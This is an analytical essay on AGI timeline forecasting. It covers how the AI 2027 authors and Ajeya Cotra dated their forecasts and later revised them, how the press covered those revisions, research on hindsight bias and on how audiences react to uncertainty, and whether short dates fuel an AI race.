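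A person can consistently decline to name a date and still claim some foresight. A doctor may be sure that forty years is too long an estimate for a patient without knowing the right number, and if the patient dies in ten, the doctor deserves credit for the direction only. Yudkowsky claimed more than a direction in 2022, when he said that Gato had not changed his view at all. If Metaculus was only then catching up with him, he must already have held an estimate near its new one or earlier, and he had not shown it to anyone. He also went beyond criticizing Cotra's method when he called her median nuts. A method can be bad whatever its critic believes about the year, but rejecting the median invites a comparison with his own, which by one reading was only about ten years earlier.

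Yudkowsky could have avoided this difficulty without announcing a year. The Oxford group wrote down their curves in 2017 and kept them private. A person who did the same could leave a dated copy with someone trustworthy and release it on a day fixed in advance. That would meet Jotto999's first three requirements and give journalists nothing to turn into a headline before then. It would not address Yudkowsky's fear that writing down a number would make his own thinking worse. If someone declines for that reason, other people can check only the claims he did make.

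## What happens when published dates pass or move?

When a forecaster changes a published date, other people can quote the old one. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two co-authors published in April 2025. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is an older example, and critics have had six years to compare her assumptions with events.

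### Why the scenario takes place in 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when he began the first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and a colleague had convinced him that AI with high benchmark scores would still be some way from doing the real job. By the time the scenario came out, Lifland's median was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project.

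AI 2027 kept its date because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Alexander also admitted in Astral Codex Ten's launch post that changing it would have been annoying. Lifland later explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view and that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one-in-five chance of things moving faster.

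A scenario built from the most likely next step at each point will usually predict events too early. One commenter on Ord's essay compared it to planning a project. Adding up the steps might give four months, but the same person would expect six after allowing for delays. Each delay is unlikely, so none gets into the story, but some will probably happen. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote down what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were improbable. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story.

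Another reader of Ord's essay thought a year between 2028 and 2030 would have been wiser, because once 2027 passed, many people would miss the point and say the authors were always wrong. Lifland replied that it is fair to choose a most likely year if the authors are open about it and it isn't at an extreme of their distribution. Someone else argued that it can be prudent to warn of a serious risk that may come sooner than people expect, even if it probably won't.

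Both defences depend on readers knowing what the year meant. *AI 2027* (2025) mentioned its uncertainty in several places, but the plainest statement came more than seven months after publication. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### The dates from 2024 to 2026

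The table shows how the two men's median dates for AGI moved. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the group said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
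| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo moved his median later by about two and a half years, and Lifland moved his later by about three and a half. Lifland's reasons included corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In 2021 his median had been 2060, so this change reversed only a small part of his earlier shift toward nearer dates.

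In January 2026 the *Guardian* covered the change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected to this story and several like it. Some of them compared modes with medians and implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Several also mistook the date shown by default on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's settings. The group has since changed the default.

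A month later Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had run at 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. They had expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence, which spans 2027 in the scenario, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

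The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure was flattering because it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors' own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure closest to the scenario's argument, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projection.

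In April 2026 the dates began to move earlier. The length of coding tasks AI could complete had kept growing quickly with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must reliably complete before it can replace a company's programmers, from three years of human work to one.

The November update was called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount the scenario didn't reach until five months later. METR's report was the biggest reason they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

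The measure that was furthest behind the scenario early in the year was ahead of it by November. AI research may have accelerated that sharply, but speedups are hard to measure and either estimate could be well off, so neither is enough to refute or confirm the scenario.

### "Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). According to his post, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *David Sacks is correct* (2025), pessimists had expected one leading model to improve itself and pull far ahead of the others, but the best models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. Fortune (2025) listed this as one of four reasons Sacks thought AI's effect on the economy was fine. Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, wrote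 that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks was arguing from competition between companies, not from the revised dates, and he added that the situation could change. The competition is some evidence against a future in which one company pulls far ahead. But *AI 2027* put its rapid take-off in 2027, so the absence of one in August 2025 matched its forecast. Krishnan's claim has a similar problem. A year of slower progress than optimists hoped for can be evidence against AGI in 2026 without being much evidence about 2030, and Kokotajlo's median had moved only to the end of 2029.

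Some critics also treated the year in the title as the authors' whole view. When a LessWrong writer published rival predictions for 2027, one of the scenario's authors replied that they all had timelines longer than 2027, and asked by what date the critic thought AGI was 50% likely. A critic can correctly call a claim overstated without naming a year, but the disagreement may be much smaller than it looks.

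In the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) guessed that by 2028 people would be saying that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. A friend of his compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising but never gets any higher. Valentine proposed that people decide in advance to stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like 2025.

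For a while Kokotajlo's record fitted this description. In December 2022 his median was about four and a half years away, and in January 2026 it was almost five. A sound forecast can behave that way, but a listener who heard only "about five years" would have been right to be suspicious. Since then his date has come much closer. Valentine's test would be more useful if he defined "basically like it does today", which he admits he can't do precisely.

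Sacks was still unworried in September 2026, when he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). By then others in the administration had become more cautious because of a demonstration rather than a forecast. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Anthropic's model Mythos, which was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120.

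### Reactions to the November update

The press reversed course as quickly as the forecasters had. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year, and that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. Readers can misread "as soon as next year" as easily as "delays timeline", because neither phrase includes the probability of the date.

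The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of the updates were late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. "Past predictive failures are not what is important," he wrote. He wants plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. This is sensible advice about planning, but someone deciding whose forecast to plan around needs to know whose past forecasts failed.

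In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he has become less comfortable with METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed in an earlier explainer. He notes that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI research may be automated soon, but think progress in other fields will then be held up by tasks such as collecting data outside the laboratory. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about that. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration.

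The gap between the two camps has narrowed. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that AI would surpass any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, gave about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, whereas in 2023 he expected nearly all remote jobs to be automated by about 2063. The two questions differ, but his forecast has clearly moved much earlier, and it moved further than Kokotajlo's did while newspapers were reporting a delay.

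In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates two claims made by people who expect superintelligence soon, one about where AI is heading and the other about how fast and how far it will go. They can be right about the direction and wrong about the speed and extent, which only dated forecasts let anyone check.

### What held up in Cotra's report

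Cotra's report is the better test of a method, because six years of data now exist for most of what she assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives her a great deal of credit. She bet that AI would improve steadily with computing power, and it did. She also came close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. Her guesses about how much computing power a human-level AI would need, which critics had mocked, did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

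Cotra's serious mistake, her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, came mainly from relying on a study of image recognition. It found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, which means the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on a task as broad as human-level intelligence would be slower, so she lengthened the halving time. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot of room for improvement, than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

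GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations to train, and Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve powers of ten. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective computing power (the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, which would cover that distance in about 22 years. Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold growth, which would cover it in about 12. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives about 13 years. This rough calculation ignores any slowdown, but changing only the growth rate moves the date from the early 2040s to the early 2030s.

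Two critics had roughly identified where the forecast could go wrong. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model like Cotra's could depend on one or two inputs, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thought Cotra's range was too narrow because she had treated the main growth rates as fixed instead of uncertain. Her forecast gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by today's typical median date.

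Most people remember only the median in Cotra's report, 2050, because they wanted a date, and the parts the report got right concern chip prices and training budgets. A single year is also easy to quote, so Yudkowsky could call 2050 nuts in retrospect without mentioning the probability Cotra had put on earlier years. Alexander admires the report but still concludes that one bad estimate can ruin a whole project.

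Because Cotra had published her inputs, other forecasters could replace the wrong ones and learn which needed more work. They could not have done this with a private guess of 2050, which would have been just as wrong.

### Who expected too little

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd also scored his own forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

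Todd could work this out only for people who had published numbers, so commentators who merely called AI overhyped do not appear in the results.

Whether forecasters underestimated AI progress depends partly on the period and the measure. Epoch AI scored survey forecasts for 2025 and found that respondents had overestimated progress on benchmarks, though not by enough to justify much of a change in their views. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model got 81%. However, they underestimated revenue by about half. Most of the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* were also too fast. Forecasters did underestimate the most recent acceleration.

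Underestimating benchmark scores doesn't prove that someone's date for AGI was too late. Epoch found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but people can also have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. According to Epoch, this view of benchmarks is a crucial difference between Lifland and the people at Mechanize, a company Erdil helped to found. High scores should shorten a timeline based on slow benchmark progress much more than one based on distrust of benchmarks.

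### Hindsight and "off on timing"

People judging an old forecast already know what happened next, and this distorts their judgement more than they realise. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century and listed four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it about 57%. Students who were told a false outcome also rated that outcome as more likely than the uninformed group did.

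In a second experiment he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not know it, and in a third to guess how people who did not know it had answered. Both groups still overestimated how likely the reported outcome was. So warning readers to ignore what they know about AI since 2020 will probably not be enough to make them judge Cotra fairly.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

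Hindsight works against people who publish forecasts. If AI surpasses human experts in 2027, many people will feel they saw it coming, and if 2027 is uneventful, the same people may feel they always knew the scenario was science fiction. Forecasters who published a probability can't make either claim, because their number is on record.

Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts whose predictions had failed were more likely than the others to make certain excuses, including that they had only been "off on timing" and the event was still coming. Tetlock had also asked experts in advance how much each outcome should change their minds. When the outcome went against them, they changed their minds less than they had said they should.

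Forecasters whose dates pass may be tempted to say that AGI is merely late, since an event with no deadline could always still happen, and sometimes they will be right. Published probabilities show when that excuse is fair. In April 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AGI would come after 2028, so arrival in 2031 would not need excusing. Cotra gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2031, so if AGI comes by then, she can fairly say that she allowed for it, but not that she expected it.

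Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading estimated that events were moving at 65% of the speed they had described, rather than offering "we were off on timing" as an excuse. That estimate affects their later dates and can itself turn out to be wrong. They revised it within months.

### Do audiences punish uncertainty?

Some forecasters may prefer a single year because they fear that a wide range makes them look ignorant. Experiments suggest that this fear is exaggerated. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons had people predict things like sports results and share prices with the help of an adviser. Advisers who gave a range or a probability were not generally rated worse than those who gave one definite answer, but people did dislike advisers who sounded unsure of themselves. An expert who confidently says "there is a 50% chance by 2035" should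 therefore be rated better than one who apologises for not really knowing.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reached a similar result in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total, using figures on subjects such as migration and global warming. Some readers saw only the figure, while others were also told that it was uncertain. Trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when readers were told in words that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, rather than shown a numerical range.

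Neither study shows what happens after a forecast seems to fail. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc came closer in a 2012 paper on weather forecasts, in which participants played a manager deciding whether to pay to salt the roads overnight. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only a predicted temperature grew reluctant to act on them. This effect was weaker among those who also saw how uncertain the forecast was, presumably because the warning made errors less surprising.

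These tasks were low-stakes and apolitical, so the results may not carry over to AGI. Newspaper readers also often never see the range. The *Guardian* presented Kokotajlo's forecast as a year, and then as a delay, however carefully he had described it on his own site.

Toby Ord worries that if a forecaster names a year for AGI and it passes quietly, the public may write off the forecaster and everyone associated with them. Academics may hope that people will understand a named year as a median, he wrote in March 2026, but most people treat it as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard of the AI 2027 scenario and so much of the press reported it as a precise prediction. If transformative AI takes until 2035, he thinks people who work on its dangers may have lost much of their influence by then.

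If 2027 ends without top-expert AI, that would be modest evidence against the *AI 2027* authors' present views. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their log score would be 0.6 to 1.5 bits worse than that of somebody who had ruled it out. Their public reputation would probably suffer much more than their score. One LessWrong writer wanted forecasters to predict this backlash publicly, and wished that *AI 2027* had done so more visibly.

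The group still got attention after the "delay" stories, at least from people who follow the subject closely. Ten months later, Mowshowitz named its update as one of the two prominent reactions to METR's estimate. It is harder to guess how the general public would react if a named year passed without incident, and Ord is right to count that as a drawback. It is mainly a drawback of naming a year, though, because a forecast like "probably before 2040, and possibly before 2030" can't be proved wrong by the end of 2027.

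### Do short dates speed up the race?

A date can also do harm if people believe it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued this in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who claimed in 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027. If superintelligence is only a few years away, governments can justify almost anything to get there first. They might nationalise AI companies or keep foreign researchers out, which would damage the cooperation that safety research needs. Scientists would also have too little time to find solutions.

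The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argues that the same pressure already affects US policy. It says the Biden and Trump administrations both used public money, executive power and a refusal to regulate to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. It also says the supposed momentum of this race gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm AI is doing now.

The AI Futures Project's side replies that short dates were already in circulation. The foreword to *AI 2027* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If independent forecasters had stayed silent, governments would have heard those dates anyway, mostly from people who wanted to build AGI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the scenario is a prediction, not a recommendation, and their November update uses the early date to argue for an industry-wide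 pause and then an international agreement. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about the odds, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

That doesn't fully remove the worry, because forecasters can't control which lesson people draw. The same November update warns that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. The update presents this as one more reason not to build such a system yet, but an official might read it as a reason to hurry and tighten security.

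It is hard to find a decision that a published forecast clearly caused. The Trump administration ended the previous government's safety-testing requirements in January 2025, before *AI 2027* came out, though Aschenbrenner's essay was already well known. The administration later became more cautious because of what Mythos could do. Forecasts are most worrying when they combine a short date with advice to win the race, as Aschenbrenner's did, because readers who accept the date are also being urged to race.
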